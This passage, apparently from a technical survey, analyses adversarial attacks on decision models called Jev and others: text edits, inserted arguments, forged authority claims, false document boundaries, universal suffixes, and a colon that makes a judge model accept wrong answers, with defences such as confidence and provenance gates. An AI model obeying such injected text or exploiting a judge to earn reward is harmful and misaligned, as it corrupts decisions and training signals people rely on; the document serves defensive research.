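Hu and colleagues tested the edits found against Jev on eight open decision models, without searching for new ones. The open models' clean accuracy partly measures their agreement with Jev because of where the labels come from. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Characters | Synonyms | Paraphrase | Flawed argument | All methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
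| Jev, with search | 92.9 | 24.1 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 77.2 | 46.3 |
| StartLux 4B-Instant | 90.4 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 81.6 | 39.4 |
| Decider-4B | 86.1 | 9.2 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 96.0 | 51.0 |
| Kev-4B | 83.5 | 12.7 | 8.0 | 8.9 | 80.6 | 41.7 |
| Open-Jev-9B | 79.6 | 8.8 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
| jevhome-ettin-1b | 64.7 | 10.3 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 93.1 | 51.7 |
| Von 1.3 | 55.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 9.8 | 74.0 | 42.1 |
| CLM v0.1 | 51.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 13.6 | 55.0 | 34.5 |
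| jevhome-E | 48.5 | 12.5 | 10.4 | 13.4 | 63.1 | 34.0 |

Character edits lost about half or more of their effect on other models, which suggests that the long search had fitted them to weaknesses specific to Jev. Flawed arguments transferred much better, and on five of the models they worked better than on Jev.

The other models faced edits optimised against Jev, so their rates are lower bounds, and a search against each of them would probably find more edits that work. The table therefore can't show that Jev is more vulnerable than the models with lower totals. It does show a serious weakness in Decider-4B and jevhome-ettin-1b, which did worse than Jev even though no search targeted them. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a later benchmark with both text and image attacks, also tests whether edits transfer to models that weren't used to select them.

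CLM and jevhome-E, the last two models in the table, choose an option by comparing embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text. They follow injected commands less often than the other models, but near-miss options flipped 60.6% of CLM's correct decisions and 83.9% of jevhome-E's. A wrong option worded almost like the right one is obviously difficult for a model that scores similarity.

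Handling harmless rewording well did not guarantee that a model would keep its correct decisions under small edits either. Open-Jev-9B scored highest of these models on JevBench, which tests whether probabilities stay coherent when a question is rephrased, but such edits still changed 45.5% of its correct decisions.

Unlike the eight open models, Jev was trained with reinforcement learning, so Hu and colleagues checked whether this training affects robustness. They compared two versions of a smaller Decider model that differ only in a reinforcement-learning stage, and their success rates differed by 0.0 points. In a second pair, the version of StartLux with added reasoning and reinforcement learning was 2.6 points more vulnerable, entirely because it followed injected commands more often. Two pairs are limited evidence, but neither suggests that reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks makes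 a model more robust.

### Behind a 0.8 confidence gate

Hu and colleagues also tested how much damage a confidence gate would prevent if it sent answers with confidence below 0.8 to a person. They used Choice and Score questions that Jev had answered correctly and above the gate in every clean call before the search. Without an attack, 99.4% of later answers stayed above the gate, and none of those were wrong. Under attack, 58.7% stayed above it, and 23.5% of those were wrong. At these rates, out of 1,000 attacked requests, the service would send 413 to a person and execute 587, of which 138 would be wrong.

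The average again hides a large difference between methods. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Edit | Above the gate | Wrong among those | Wrong and executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 85.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Synonyms | 78.6% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Characters | 72.7% | 10.0% | 7.3% |
| Flawed argument | 33.3% | 81.6% | 27.2% |
| Command to change the task | 42.1% | 98.1% | 41.3% |

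The gate stops nearly all the errors caused by synonyms and paraphrases, but it sends 14% to 21% of those requests to a person. It is much less useful against arguments and commands, because many of the wrong answers have high confidence. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cuts the share of wrong decisions among those executed to 7.9%, but the service then automates only 37.7% of attacked requests.

Other models fail differently. Kev-4B loses confidence under attack, so only 2.5% of its attacked requests end in a wrong automated action, but about half need a person to handle them. Decider-4B stays confident, and 33.3% of its attacked requests end in a wrong automated action.

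An attacker who knew about the gate could probably do better than these figures suggest, because the search stops once a wrong answer leads by 0.1, which is far too little to pass a gate at 0.8. The attacker would keep searching until the confidence rose above the threshold. In the virtual-card example, a third party's opinion moved Jev to "balance" with a confidence of 0.35 to 0.47, so a gated service would have sent the request to a person. *JevBreak* also found that a confidence threshold doesn't reliably screen out its attack.

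## Adding one sentence to the evidence

In Hu and colleagues' tests, inserted arguments flipped far more of Jev's decisions than typos or synonyms did, but only language models judged whether those arguments left the correct answer unchanged. Four other attacks also add new text without changing the original text, the question or the options. They differ mainly in what the new text may contain. *JevOut* inserts background sentences that can include new facts, while LEVER, the attack in *Same Facts, Different Decision*, adds comments that can't. The passages in *JevBreak* may simply assert the wrong answer, and those in *FlipJev* are close to gibberish.

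| Attack | Added text | Budget | Models | What counts as success | Success on Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *JevOut* | One to four natural sentences | 64 calls | 4 | The model picks one wrong option, fixed in advance | 61.4% |
| LEVER | Up to ten labelled comments with no new facts | 100 calls | 6 | The model gives any wrong answer, by a margin of at least 0.1 | 34.7% |
| *JevBreak* | One passage at the end of one field | 256 calls | 7 | The model picks the attacker's option, and does so again in a fresh call | 36.6% (version 1.13), 31.6% (1.14) |
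| *FlipJev*, one document | Up to 32 tokens at the end, with no word for the topic | 2,000 calls | Jev only | A confident "yes" becomes "no", and does so again in two of three further calls | 32% |
| *FlipJev*, many documents | The same | 5,000 candidates | Jev only | An unseen document gets "no" in most of ten calls | 43% |

The first two attacks can make more than one edit. In *JevOut*, however, adding a single sentence flipped 41.5% of Jev's correct decisions. LEVER removes any comment that isn't needed for the flip.

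### Background sentences

*JevOut* targets the wrong option $t$ that the model originally considers most probable. A language model writes a sentence that should make this option look more plausible without making it correct, and a separate call to the same language model checks the result. If the sentence passes, the search computes a logarithmic version of JevAdvBench's loss, with one fixed wrong option as the target:

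$$m=\log\frac{p_t}{\max_{c\neq t}p_c}$$

The search tends to add its next sentence to a version with a high $m$, even if the decision hasn't changed yet.

On a climate-ethics question, Jev gave the correct option a probability of 0.97. After one sentence about consequences for later generations was added, it gave the target option 0.54. The attack's success rate on Jev ranged from 40.0% on legal arguments to 85.7% on choosing an agent's next software tool. The rate was 72.6% on OpenSourceJev, 73.2% on Von and 64.9% on an ordinary Qwen language model that scores the options. The attack succeeded less often on confident decisions, but it still worked 45.5% of the time when Jev had given the correct option a probability of at least 0.9.

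These experiments also help separate the effect of feedback from the effect of making many attempts, which JevAdvBench did not do. With the same 64 calls, writing each sentence from scratch flipped 48.0% of Jev's decisions, 13 percentage points less than building on earlier sentences. In a smaller test on 140 decisions, choosing which sentences to build on by their probabilities raised the flip rate by 7.1 percentage points compared with choosing by the returned answer alone.

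The search counts a flip as a success after a single call and doesn't repeat the call to confirm it, so a few of the close flips may be noise. Noise is unlikely to explain most of the flips, because the target reached a probability of at least 0.7 on 45.1% of Jev's correct decisions.

### Comments without new facts

LEVER imitates an outsider who comments on a case. The application places each comment after the record and labels it as external. A language model writes each comment using one of four "levers": reinterpreting a fact in the record, adding a step of reasoning, proposing another reading of the question's criterion, or arguing that a different option fits better. A verifier that doesn't know the correct answer rejects comments that state a new fact about the case, contradict the record, give a command, or claim authority.

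In one case, two comments described a sarcastic phrase in a review as praise. Jev's rating of the review rose from 0.50 to 2.01 on a scale from 0 to 4.

The attack flipped 75 of 216 correct decisions. It succeeded on 65.7% of questions that call for an overall judgement about a long story, 22.0% of yes-or-no questions and 19.0% of sentiment ratings. When the researchers repeated each successful request five times, 72 of the 75 flips recurred every time. The five open models were more vulnerable than Jev, with flip rates of 47% to 67% compared with 15% to 31% on the same items.

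The main difficulty is getting the writer to argue without inventing facts. On a subset of 59 items, replacing the four levers with a general request to persuade reduced the flips from 21 to 5, largely because the verifier rejected every opening comment on 31 items. Without the verifier, the flips rose to 30. With a stronger writer, GPT-6 Luna, the share of items with a flip that passed an independent check for new facts rose from 34% to 58%. The main result therefore probably understates what a well-equipped attacker could do.

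### Forcing every wrong answer

*JevBreak* tests whether an attacker can choose which wrong answer the model gives. It uses 240 records from 16 tasks in Decision Bench, a benchmark built from real data, and treats every wrong option on every record as a separate target. That gives 990 targets for each of seven models. The search combines up to four components: a false document boundary, a claim of authority, a statement of the answer and an instruction to return it.

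Jev rounds its probabilities, so an unlikely target can stay at 0.00 while the attacker makes progress. Until the target reaches 0.01, the search therefore favours passages that lower the leading option's probability and spread the rest more evenly. A passage that lowers the leading option from 0.93 to 0.71 is worth keeping even if the target still shows 0.00.

An attacker has full control of a record if, for each wrong answer, they can find an attack that makes the model choose it. For example, a ticket might have four options, where "technical" is correct and "billing", "delivery" and "returns" are wrong. The attacker searches separately for a passage that produces each wrong answer. If they find one for "billing" and one for "delivery" but none for "returns", they have reached two thirds of the wrong answers and do not have full control. If all three searches succeed on a second ticket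 with the same options, the attacker has full control of that one. Over both tickets, the targeted success rate is 5/6, or 83%, but the full-control rate is 1/2, or 50%.

| Model | Targeted success | Full control | Full control, six or more options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 31.6% | 20.2% | 2 of 105 |
| Jev 1.13 | 36.6% | 21.9% | 1 of 105 |
| strands-2B | 57.3% | 39.6% | 13 of 102 |
| clef | 69.1% | 37.6% | 27 of 103 |
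| Decider-4B | 78.9% | 58.5% | 51 of 101 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 88.2% | 77.2% | 66 of 103 |
| GLiNER2.5 | 99.4% | 98.1% | 93 of 93 |

These rates cover only the records that the model answered correctly before the edit, which were 65% of all records for GLiNER2.5. Full control of Jev is rare when a record has many options, and most cases come from records with two or three.

Successful attacks also cluster on the same records. If each attack on Jev 1.14 had an independent 31.6% chance of success, the attacks for all four wrong answers would succeed on about 1% of five-option records. They all succeeded on 17 of 59, or 29%. Many of these records probably come from the task of identifying which file a bug fix changed. Against each model, at least 83% of attacks on that task succeeded.

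A success counts only if a new, uncached call confirms it, which guards against chance flips and stored answers. Before that call, the target must lead its nearest rival by a log ratio of 0.20, roughly 0.55 to 0.45. One confirming call is a fairly weak test, because a passage that wins only 20% of the time still passes it 20% of the time. The same passage would pass a two-out-of-three test only 10% of the time.

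A review threshold protects some models much more than others. The study treats decisions with a probability of at least 0.85 as automatic. On four models, including both versions of Jev, attackers could turn only 0.3% to 4.9% of these decisions into wrong answers that also reached 0.85. The figure was about one in five for Decider-4B and GPT-6 Luna, and nearly nine in ten for GLiNER2.5. As with JevAdvBench, the search wasn't designed to find wrong answers above the threshold, so these figures may be too low. Even failed attacks pushed 66% to 91% of the automatic decisions below 0.85 and into review.

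Results for one version or interface don't fully carry over to another. Jev 1.14 resisted 107 attacks that had worked on 1.13 but was vulnerable to 57 that 1.13 had resisted. Targeted success against GPT-6 Luna fell from 88.2% with OpenAI's decision interface to 76.5% with an ordinary chat interface, and full control fell from 77.2% to 45.2%. The two interfaces differ in several ways, including the prompt and the precision of the probabilities, so the cause of these drops is unclear.

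### One text for many inputs

Unlike the other attacks, which use new text for each case, *FlipJev* looks for a short suffix that works on documents the attacker has never tested. It starts from a seed phrase and repeatedly swaps, adds and deletes words, keeping the 16 best versions. Because no language model writes the candidates, 2,000 queries take about two minutes and cost about $0.10.

Each of the nine main datasets has one yes-or-no question, such as whether a news item is about sport. The attacks used only documents for which the correct answer was "yes" and Jev gave "yes" a probability of at least 0.8. Searching separately for each document flipped the answer on 58 of 180 documents. The search for a universal suffix scored each candidate by its average effect on ten training documents. The nine universal suffixes, one per dataset, flipped the answer on 114 of 264 unseen documents,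 while a neutral note flipped none.

A universal suffix surprisingly beat a search tailored to the document, but the universal search was allowed 25 times as many calls. It could test 5,000 candidates on ten documents each, for a total of 50,000 calls, compared with 2,000 for a single document. Most of the single-document successes came after 1,000 calls, and the success rate was still rising when the search reached its limit.

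Some suffixes also worked on other tasks. Across 72 pairings of a suffix with another dataset, the average flip rate was 18%. One suffix, found on full scientific papers, flipped 90% to 100% of the documents in five other datasets. On its own dataset it flipped only 50%, possibly because those documents were much longer.

Many of the suffixes resemble a garbled question about whether the negative answer is right, but shuffling their words removed the effect completely. Telling Jev to ignore instructions in the document didn't help. In the same retest, 155 of the 264 documents flipped with this warning and 122 without it. The answer format mattered more, as the suffixes that flipped a Noul on five datasets left the answer to the equivalent Choice question correct on all 150 documents. Asking the question both ways would therefore catch these suffixes, but not suffixes optimised against both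 formats. The Choice format can also be attacked, and a search aimed at it flipped 22 of 60 documents.

Jev's probabilities for identical requests varied with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04 on attacked emails, so the search needs its confirming calls.

### When a changed decision is a mistake

Suppose a ticket reports that an app crashes on startup, and someone adds that the customer's card was declined that morning. If the model's label changes to "billing", the change may be an error caused by an irrelevant detail, or it may reflect a reasonable inference that the app locks out customers who haven't paid, and a flip rate counts both cases the same way.

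*JevOut* allows new facts as long as the original answer remains the only correct one. An automatic checker enforces this rule without being told which wrong option the attack targets. However, the checker is the same language model that writes the sentences, so a pass shows only that this model still rated the original answer best.

The human check is better evidence. Three annotators judged 250 texts that had caused flips and 100 that hadn't, without knowing which were which. A majority found 229 of the 250 (91.6%) natural, answer-preserving and free of decisive new evidence, compared with 93 of the 100, so invalid texts can't explain most of the flips. If the sample is typical of Jev, about 56% of its correct decisions can be flipped by a valid text, compared with 61.4% when invalid texts are included.

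*Same Facts, Different Decision* objects that it may be right for a decision to change when new facts are added. In its rerun of the *JevOut* code, 99 of 125 successful attacks added new facts. Two human auditors both found a new fact in 17 of 30 sampled *JevOut* successes and in none of 30 LEVER successes. These results show that the *JevOut* sentences often add facts, which the attack openly permits, but not that those facts change the correct answer.

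The auditors also judged that second question but barely agreed with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.08 that rose only to 0.14 after clearer instructions. The *JevOut* annotators had an agreement of 0.79 on whether the original answer was still correct. It is hard to say which result is more typical, because the two studies used different samples and instructions, and kappa can be low when almost all verdicts are the same. Careful people probably disagree on at least some of these cases.

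LEVER's ban on new facts is meant to avoid that judgement. Let $F$ be the facts of the case and $R$ the rule that the question sets, so that the correct decision is

$$D^*=R(F)$$

A comment that changes neither $F$ nor $R$ can't change $D^*$. If the model was right without the comment and gives a different answer with it, the new answer must be wrong, and nobody has to assess it on its merits.

The argument is sound if the benchmark's label is correct and the comment leaves both parts unchanged. It is weakest on $R$, because the most effective lever proposes another reading of the criterion. That lever supplied 62% of the successes that needed only one comment. If a question is vague enough to allow two readings, a reasonable person might accept the other one. Without this lever, LEVER still flipped 15 of 58 items, compared with 20 with it.

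*JevBreak* keeps every byte of the original record and asserts that a human would still give the same answer, but it doesn't test this on people. Keeping the record intact doesn't guarantee this, because a forged reviewer's note adds a new claim about the case. Real records contain genuine notes of this kind, and a model should consider them. In a test with fixed templates, a bare command moved GPT-6 Luna to the attacker's answer 1.2% of the time. Adding a false statement that someone had already approved that answer raised this to 68.2%.

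In the bug-fix task, the correct answer is the file that the developers changed. Added text can't affect that answer, so a flip is an error. But a careful engineer who had only the bug report might also be misled by a plausible file name in it. The study therefore shows that someone who can write in the text field can often choose the model's decision, but not that a human reader would have resisted the same text. For a company that acts on these decisions, that control is a security failure whether or not a human would also have been misled.

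*FlipJev* mostly avoids the dispute by banning words related to the question's topic. An article about sport is still about sport after a string of words about "no" and "accurate" is added. The ban suits questions about a text's topic but not questions about its tone. Added words can change a film review's sentiment, so the researchers left film reviews out of their totals.

### Why the success rates can't be ranked

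Much of the gap between the 61.4% for *JevOut* and the 36.6% for *JevBreak* on Jev 1.13 comes from how the studies count. The *JevBreak* rate covers every wrong option, however implausible, while the *JevOut* rate covers only the most plausible wrong option on each question. If we count by record instead, the *JevBreak* attacks forced at least one wrong answer on about 152 of the 236 records that Jev 1.13 initially answered correctly, or 64%.

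LEVER's rate also depends on the definition of success. It rises from 34.7% to 44.9% if flips that cross the boundary by less than the required margin are included. The budgets also differ. *JevOut* doesn't count sentences that its checker rejects toward its budget, while *FlipJev* allows 2,000 calls but doesn't allow a language model to write any text.

The long stories come closest to a fair comparison, because *Same Facts, Different Decision* ran LEVER and *JevOut* on them with the same version of Jev and the same writer model. LEVER flipped 44 of 67 decisions and *JevOut* flipped 40, even though *JevOut* had to reach a particular wrong option. After an independent check for new facts and other violations, 40 of LEVER's flips and 2 of *JevOut*'s remained. The paper's headline claim that LEVER is 2.8 times as successful comes from applying this check to all the test items. The claim is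 correct under LEVER's rules, but LEVER filtered its text by those rules during the search, while *JevOut* was allowed to break them.

### Ignoring comments from untrusted sources

*Same Facts, Different Decision* also proposes a defence, the Provenance Gate, which relies on who wrote each comment, not its content. The application removes the untrusted comments, has the model decide again, and uses the new answer. If the two answers differ, the gate reports an attempted change.

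Suppose Jev routes a ticket to "technical", then changes its answer to "billing" after an outside comment is added. The application already has the answer from before the comment, so it keeps "technical" without another query. If an authorised employee has also added a note, the gate needs one more query, containing the ticket and the note but not the outside comment. The gate also uses this query to check whether the note changes the decision rule instead of the facts. If the note changes the decision and the model doesn't confirm that the note leaves the rule unchanged, the case goes to a person.

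The gate blocked all 75 successful attacks on Jev, holding 74 changes and sending one borderline case to a person. Instructions and markers that told Jev to distrust the comments blocked 41% to 57% of these attacks. When LEVER searched again with these defences in place, its successes fell by only 24% to 38%. A confidence gate at 0.8 blocked 64% of the original attacks but would have sent 26% of correct, unattacked decisions to reviewers.

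The gate's perfect score follows from its design, since text it removes can't affect the answer, so what it blocks by mistake is more informative. In a small test with 18 records, it wrongly held back none of the authorised changes of fact on Jev, 6.2% on strands and 45.5% on the smallest open model. It also ignores correct objections from outsiders unless an authorised person passes them on, and it can't fix mistakes the model makes even without the comments.

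The gate works only if the software can identify the untrusted text. The sentences in *JevOut* appear unlabelled inside the record, and those in *JevBreak* extend the complaint or bug report that the model has to judge. If a customer writes the whole ticket, removing the customer's text leaves the model nothing to judge.

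## One colon in a graded answer

It is hard to say whether an added comment or background sentence changes the correct decision, and studies of such attacks disagree. Liu (2026), in *Adversarial Cues in Decision Models Used as Judges*, avoided this problem by having Jev grade replies that ended in a wrong number. The edit added one colon to each reply. With the request's fields in one order, the colon raised the number of wrong answers Jev accepted from 2 to 52 out of 200. With the fields in another order, Jev accepted none, with or without the colon.

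### Judges that accept punctuation

A judge is a model that grades another model's output. Developers use judges to score benchmarks and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, so a judge that accepts wrong answers can train a model to produce more of them.

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a training run that collapsed because the model had learned to reply with openers such as "Solution", which its judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking as correct. They then tested a range of judges on ten replies that contained no answer, giving each judge the reference answer as well. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-72B accepted a lone colon as correct 90.8% of the time, GPT-4o 24.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet 15.0%. When they removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's average error rate on GSM8K over the ten replies fell from 87.6% to zero. These judges are now old,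 and a judge retrained on 20,000 opening sentences marked as wrong accepted almost none of the replies.

Other attacks use short phrases. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024) found that adding one five-token phrase to any text could greatly raise the score a judge gave it, though the attack worked less well on judges that compared two texts. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) searched a model's own likely next tokens for short strings that turn a judge's "no" into "yes". Liu began the colon study with a similar search, but the colon came from later manual experiments. This colon differs from the one in Zhao and colleagues' tests because the reply already contains an answer.

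### Why the required verdict is certain

Each reply in Liu's test has three lines: the correct number, six random letters, and a final answer with a wrong number. In one example, the question is how many points the Lions won by, and the reference answer is 14. The reply's lines are "14", "Wmepnu" and "Final answer: 54." The edit adds a colon to the second line, making it "Wmepnu:".

Jev's instructions are to compare only the final answer with the reference, without solving the question again. The final answer is 54 and the reference is 14, so the verdict has to be "incorrect", and the colon doesn't change the 54. A few lines of code can check this for every reply. The verdict holds even if the dataset's reference is wrong, because Jev is also instructed not to challenge the reference.

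The certainty depends on this grading rule. In an earlier experiment, Liu asked Jev whether the evidence supported the whole reply, which is debatable when a reply contains both a right and a wrong number. Putting the word "Actual" between the numbers raised acceptances from 82 to 177 out of 240, but Liu couldn't establish how many of those acceptances were errors. Under the final-answer rule, the same word did not increase acceptances.

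Liu used two versions of the final-answer rule. One has the output labels "correct", "incorrect" and "no answer". The other adds the label "ambiguous" and a provision that a later revision replaces an earlier answer. Its instruction comes from *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of how well Jev grades answers.

### Two orders for the same request

The state in these requests is a JSON object with three fields. Liu's program first sent them in the order it had added them: question, trusted reference, model reply. It also sent them in alphabetical order, which puts the model reply first, then the question and the reference. Programmers often sort keys this way so that the same data always produces the same text, which helps with caching and digital signatures.

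*RFC 8259* (Bray, 2017), the JSON standard, defines an object as an unordered collection, so by that definition the two requests are identical. But rendering has to put the fields in some order.

Liu's program sorted every object in the request, not only the state. With three labels, the options were already in alphabetical order and didn't move. With four, "ambiguous" moved from last to first. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) found that reordering the options alone changed 5.8% to 20.0% of Jev's answers, depending on the dataset. Option order can't explain the result with three labels, though.

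### The 200-question test

Half of the questions came from GSM8K and half from DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset in which many answers are numbers. Each dataset contributed 50 "near" replies, whose final number was one more than the correct number $X$, and 50 "far" replies, whose final number was $X+\max(2|X|,40)$. The final number in a far reply is 54 when the correct number is 14, and 900 when it is 300.

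Jev accepted this many of the 200 wrong answers:

| Labels | Key order | Without colon | With colon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Insertion | 0 | 0 |
| Three | Sorted | 2 | 52 |
| Four | Insertion | 0 | 0 |
| Four | Sorted | 6 | 53 |

Liu wanted to know whether the effect of the colon depends on the key order, which statisticians call an interaction. Let $A_i$ be 1 if Jev accepts the wrong answer to question $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The interaction for that question is

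$$D_i=\big[A_i(\text{colon, sorted})-A_i(\text{no colon, sorted})\big]-\big[A_i(\text{colon, insertion})-A_i(\text{no colon, insertion})\big]$$

The first bracket is the colon's effect in sorted order and the second is its effect in insertion order. With three labels, the average over all questions is

$$\frac{52-2}{200}-\frac{0-0}{200}=0.25$$

or 25 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 31. With four labels it is (53 − 6)/200, or 23.5 points. Simply comparing 52 acceptances with 0 would give 26 points, but one of those points comes from the key order alone, since Jev accepted two of the sorted replies even without the colon.

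Every question appears in all four conditions, so differences in question difficulty cancel out. With three labels in sorted order, the colon changed 50 verdicts from "incorrect" to "correct" and none the other way. If the colon had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and the chance of all 50 going the same way would be $2\times 0.5^{50}$, about 2 in $10^{15}$.

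Nearly all of the flips occurred on far numbers. With three labels, the colon flipped 48 of the 100 far replies and 2 of the 100 near ones, and with four labels it flipped 45 and 2. The 25 points therefore depend on the even mix of near and far numbers, and a test with only far numbers would have given almost 50. The gap between near and far is surprising, because an answer that is off by one seems easier to mistake for the right one. Far numbers are larger, often have more digits and are less plausible as answers, and any of these could matter. The near and far numbers were also paired with different questions. That probably doesn't explain a gap of 2 against 48, but trying both on the same questions would settle it.

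### Jev passed the ordinary checks

A judge that often misgrades simple replies would be unreliable with or without a colon, so Liu also tested four kinds of reply that a competent judge should handle. The pass mark was 190 out of 200 for the first three and 180 for the last. Jev graded this many correctly:

| Reply | Three labels, insertion | Three labels, sorted | Four labels, insertion | Four labels, sorted |
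|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct number alone | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong number alone | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| "Final answer" with the wrong number | 192 | 200 | 193 | 198 |
| Wrong number, then the correct final answer | 200 | 197 | 200 | 200 |

Jev did slightly better with the keys in sorted order. With three labels it made 3 errors in sorted order and 8 in the other order, and with four labels it made 2 and 7. A developer who chose the key order by comparing these error counts would have picked sorted order, in which the colon edit works.

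The replies in the last row also have a colon after the random letters, and Jev nearly always accepted them, so the colon doesn't simply make Jev grade the first number. But a judge that accepts any reply containing the reference number would also pass this control, so passing it doesn't show whether Jev still grades the final answer when the colon is there.

### GPT-6 Sol and its missing responses

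Liu ran the three-label version on GPT-6 Sol, a generative model from OpenAI, and found no accepted wrong answers in any of the four conditions. Six of the 3,440 calls failed in transit, and Liu didn't resend them. Four of the six belonged to the main comparison, which left 196 complete questions.

Even with the missing calls included, the effect could not be as large as Jev's. Of the four missing calls, two were for replies with a colon in sorted order, one was for a reply without a colon in sorted order, and one was for a reply without a colon in insertion order. An acceptance would raise the interaction in the formula above for three of these calls and lower it for the other. The interaction for all 200 questions must therefore lie between −1/200 and +3/200, or −0.5 and +1.5 points.

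Liu's formal interval for other questions of the same kind is ±38.8 points, which is very wide because the method assumes almost nothing about the data. A simpler calculation is more informative. If GPT-6 Sol accepted 1.5% of sorted replies with a colon, it would have only about a 5% chance of accepting none of the 198 it graded.

GPT-6 Sol was clearly the better judge here, but Liu estimates that it cost roughly 40 times as much per call. It may still be sensitive to order in other tasks. *ChronosAttack* (2026) reports that, in a cloud-computing task, reordering the same tool results within a single prompt raised the rate at which GPT-5.6 Sol chose the attacker's target from 10% to 60%.

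### The null result that led to key order

Liu first saw the colon effect in late September, when Jev accepted 10 of 54 wrong answers with the colon and none without it. In a test on 16 new questions, Jev accepted 6 wrong answers with the colon and none without it. On 7 October, Liu tried 200 new questions and the effect disappeared. With three labels, Jev accepted one wrong answer with the colon and one without it. With four labels, it accepted one with the colon and none without it.

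The questions and the date had both changed, so the early results might have been a fluke of those questions, or TypeSafe might have changed the service. But when Liu reconstructed the full requests, it turned out that the model's reply had also moved, from first in the state in the earlier programs to last in the new one.

Liu then sent 28 of the same 200 questions in both orders. In sorted order, the colon raised acceptances from 2 to 8 with three labels and from 1 to 6 with four. In insertion order, Jev accepted none.

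This was a good reason to suspect key order but not a proper test of it. Two experiments differ in many ways, and a researcher who checks enough of them will probably find one that fits the results by chance. The 28 questions also came from the experiment that had prompted the search. Liu therefore fixed the prediction, sample size and statistical tests in advance and drew 200 questions that hadn't appeared in any of 91 earlier files. The new result could easily have contradicted the prediction, so it is much stronger evidence than the first 28 questions.

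In the new test, Liu's program also mixed the two key orders and sent all the Jev requests for the 200 questions within about 21 minutes, so an update to the service partway through couldn't have affected only one order.

### What Liu recorded about each request

Liu's records include the exact body of each request with its keys in order, a hash (a short fingerprint of the text), and a second hash that ignores key order. They also include the returned label, Jev's probabilities and the model version, which was jev-1.13.0 throughout. Liu can use these records to show that the paired requests had the same content and that the colon was present when the request was sent.

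The records can't show directly what TypeSafe's software did next, but the verdicts show some of it. The key order and, in sorted order, the colon each changed at least 50 verdicts with three labels, so both must have reached the model in some form.

The colon changed no verdicts in insertion order, but it seems to have shifted the probabilities. In the null experiment of 7 October, which used that order, adding the colon raised Jev's probability for "correct" on 113 of 200 questions, and the average change across all 200 was an increase of 0.0165. When Liu resent identical requests without the colon in an earlier study, the probability rose in only 28 of 160 comparisons. The two studies used different questions and key orders, but the gap is large enough that the colon almost certainly reached the model in insertion order too and had too little effect to change a verdict.

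Liu also sent each main request twice. In insertion order, no verdict changed. In sorted order with three labels, two of the 200 verdicts changed without the colon and 16 changed with it. The noise floor is about 1% for the original replies and 8% for the edited ones, probably because the colon moves many decisions close to the boundary. Total acceptances were similar, at 52 on the main call and 48 on the duplicate, and at least 42 wrong answers were accepted both times. With four labels, the totals were 53 and 59, and at least 50 wrong answers were accepted both times.

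The paper reports no token counts for the hosted models, so we can't use them to check whether the colon reached the model. The tokeniser is also unknown, so the colon might be a token of its own or might change how the letters before it split. Liu's estimate of $0.15 for 6,880 Jev calls works out at about 520 input tokens per call at Tang and Zheng's price of $0.042 per million tokens. But the estimate is deliberately conservative, so we can't use it to detect a difference of one token.

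A second program recalculated the results from the saved responses. But both programs were Liu's, and Liu had not yet published the records, so this was not an independent replication.

### Why the colon works

The cause is unknown. Sorting moved the model's reply ahead of the question and the reference, but it also rearranged other parts of the request, and Liu didn't test these changes separately. Numerical rounding is an unlikely explanation. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) found that rounding can still change the answer of a model designed to ignore option order, but in at most 0.06% of the pairs of orders compared.

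If the position of the reply turns out to be the cause, a developer could create or remove the weakness by renaming a field, though nobody has tested this. When fields are sorted alphabetically, "model_reply" comes before "question", but "reply" would come after it.

The colon may make Jev give more weight to the first number. Liu tested this on 24 made-up items, keeping the reply the same and changing the reference. When the reference matched the first number, the colon raised the score for "correct" (its share of the combined probability of "correct" and "incorrect") by an average of 30.9 points. When the reference matched the final number, the colon lowered the score by 7.7 points. Both changes are in the expected direction.

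However, before the edit the scores were close to 0 in the first case and at 1 in the second, so they had little room to move any other way. The colon might make Jev less certain and slightly more inclined to say "correct". Suppose Jev's internal score for "correct" over "incorrect" is −3 in the first case and 3 in the second, and the colon changes each score $m$ to $0.2m+1$. The new scores are 0.4 and 1.6, so the first verdict flips to "correct" and the second becomes less certain, as in the experiment, even though the colon hasn't given the first number any extra weight.

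Researchers can inspect the internals of open models, but Liu found none that could substitute for Jev. All five open decision models in the study failed the ordinary checks that Jev passed. With compressed weights, the colon raised CLM's acceptances from 42 to 61 out of 80. In a rerun at higher precision, CLM accepted every reply, including the plainly wrong ones.

### How much it matters in practice

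Liu's replies start with the correct answer, and someone who knows the correct answer could submit it alone. A model that gives several numbers in one reply is a more realistic danger, especially during training, where it would be rewarded whenever the judge mistakenly accepted one of them. Liu does not estimate how often this happens. In an earlier experiment with replies written without access to the reference, Jev accepted none of the 29 replies that had a clearly wrong number.

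A confidence gate might catch many of the errors. *JEV-as-a-Judge* considers one that sends an answer to a stronger judge, rather than the human reviewer, when the top probability is below 0.9. Two wrong answers that Jev accepted in Liu's earlier studies had probabilities of 0.56 and 0.77, so both would have gone to the stronger judge. But these are hand-picked examples, and the paper doesn't give the probabilities for the 52 wrong answers accepted in the main test.

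Putting the keys in insertion order stopped this edit from working, but it doesn't make Jev a reliable judge of replies with several numbers. In the 7 October experiment, Liu also tested replies in which both numbers were wrong. With three labels and insertion order, Jev accepted 15 of 200 without a colon and 19 with one, while GPT-6 Sol accepted none.

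## Renaming an answer option

In a typed decision model, an option's definition should set the rule, and its name should only report the answer. In September 2026, Sun, Xu and colleagues tested this in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* by swapping only the definitions of two options. When the options were named "yes" and "no", the swap flipped 76.9% of decisions by Laya, an open model, and 32.5% of those by Jev. When the names were "0" and "1", it flipped 6.5% and 2.1%.

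### One swapped question

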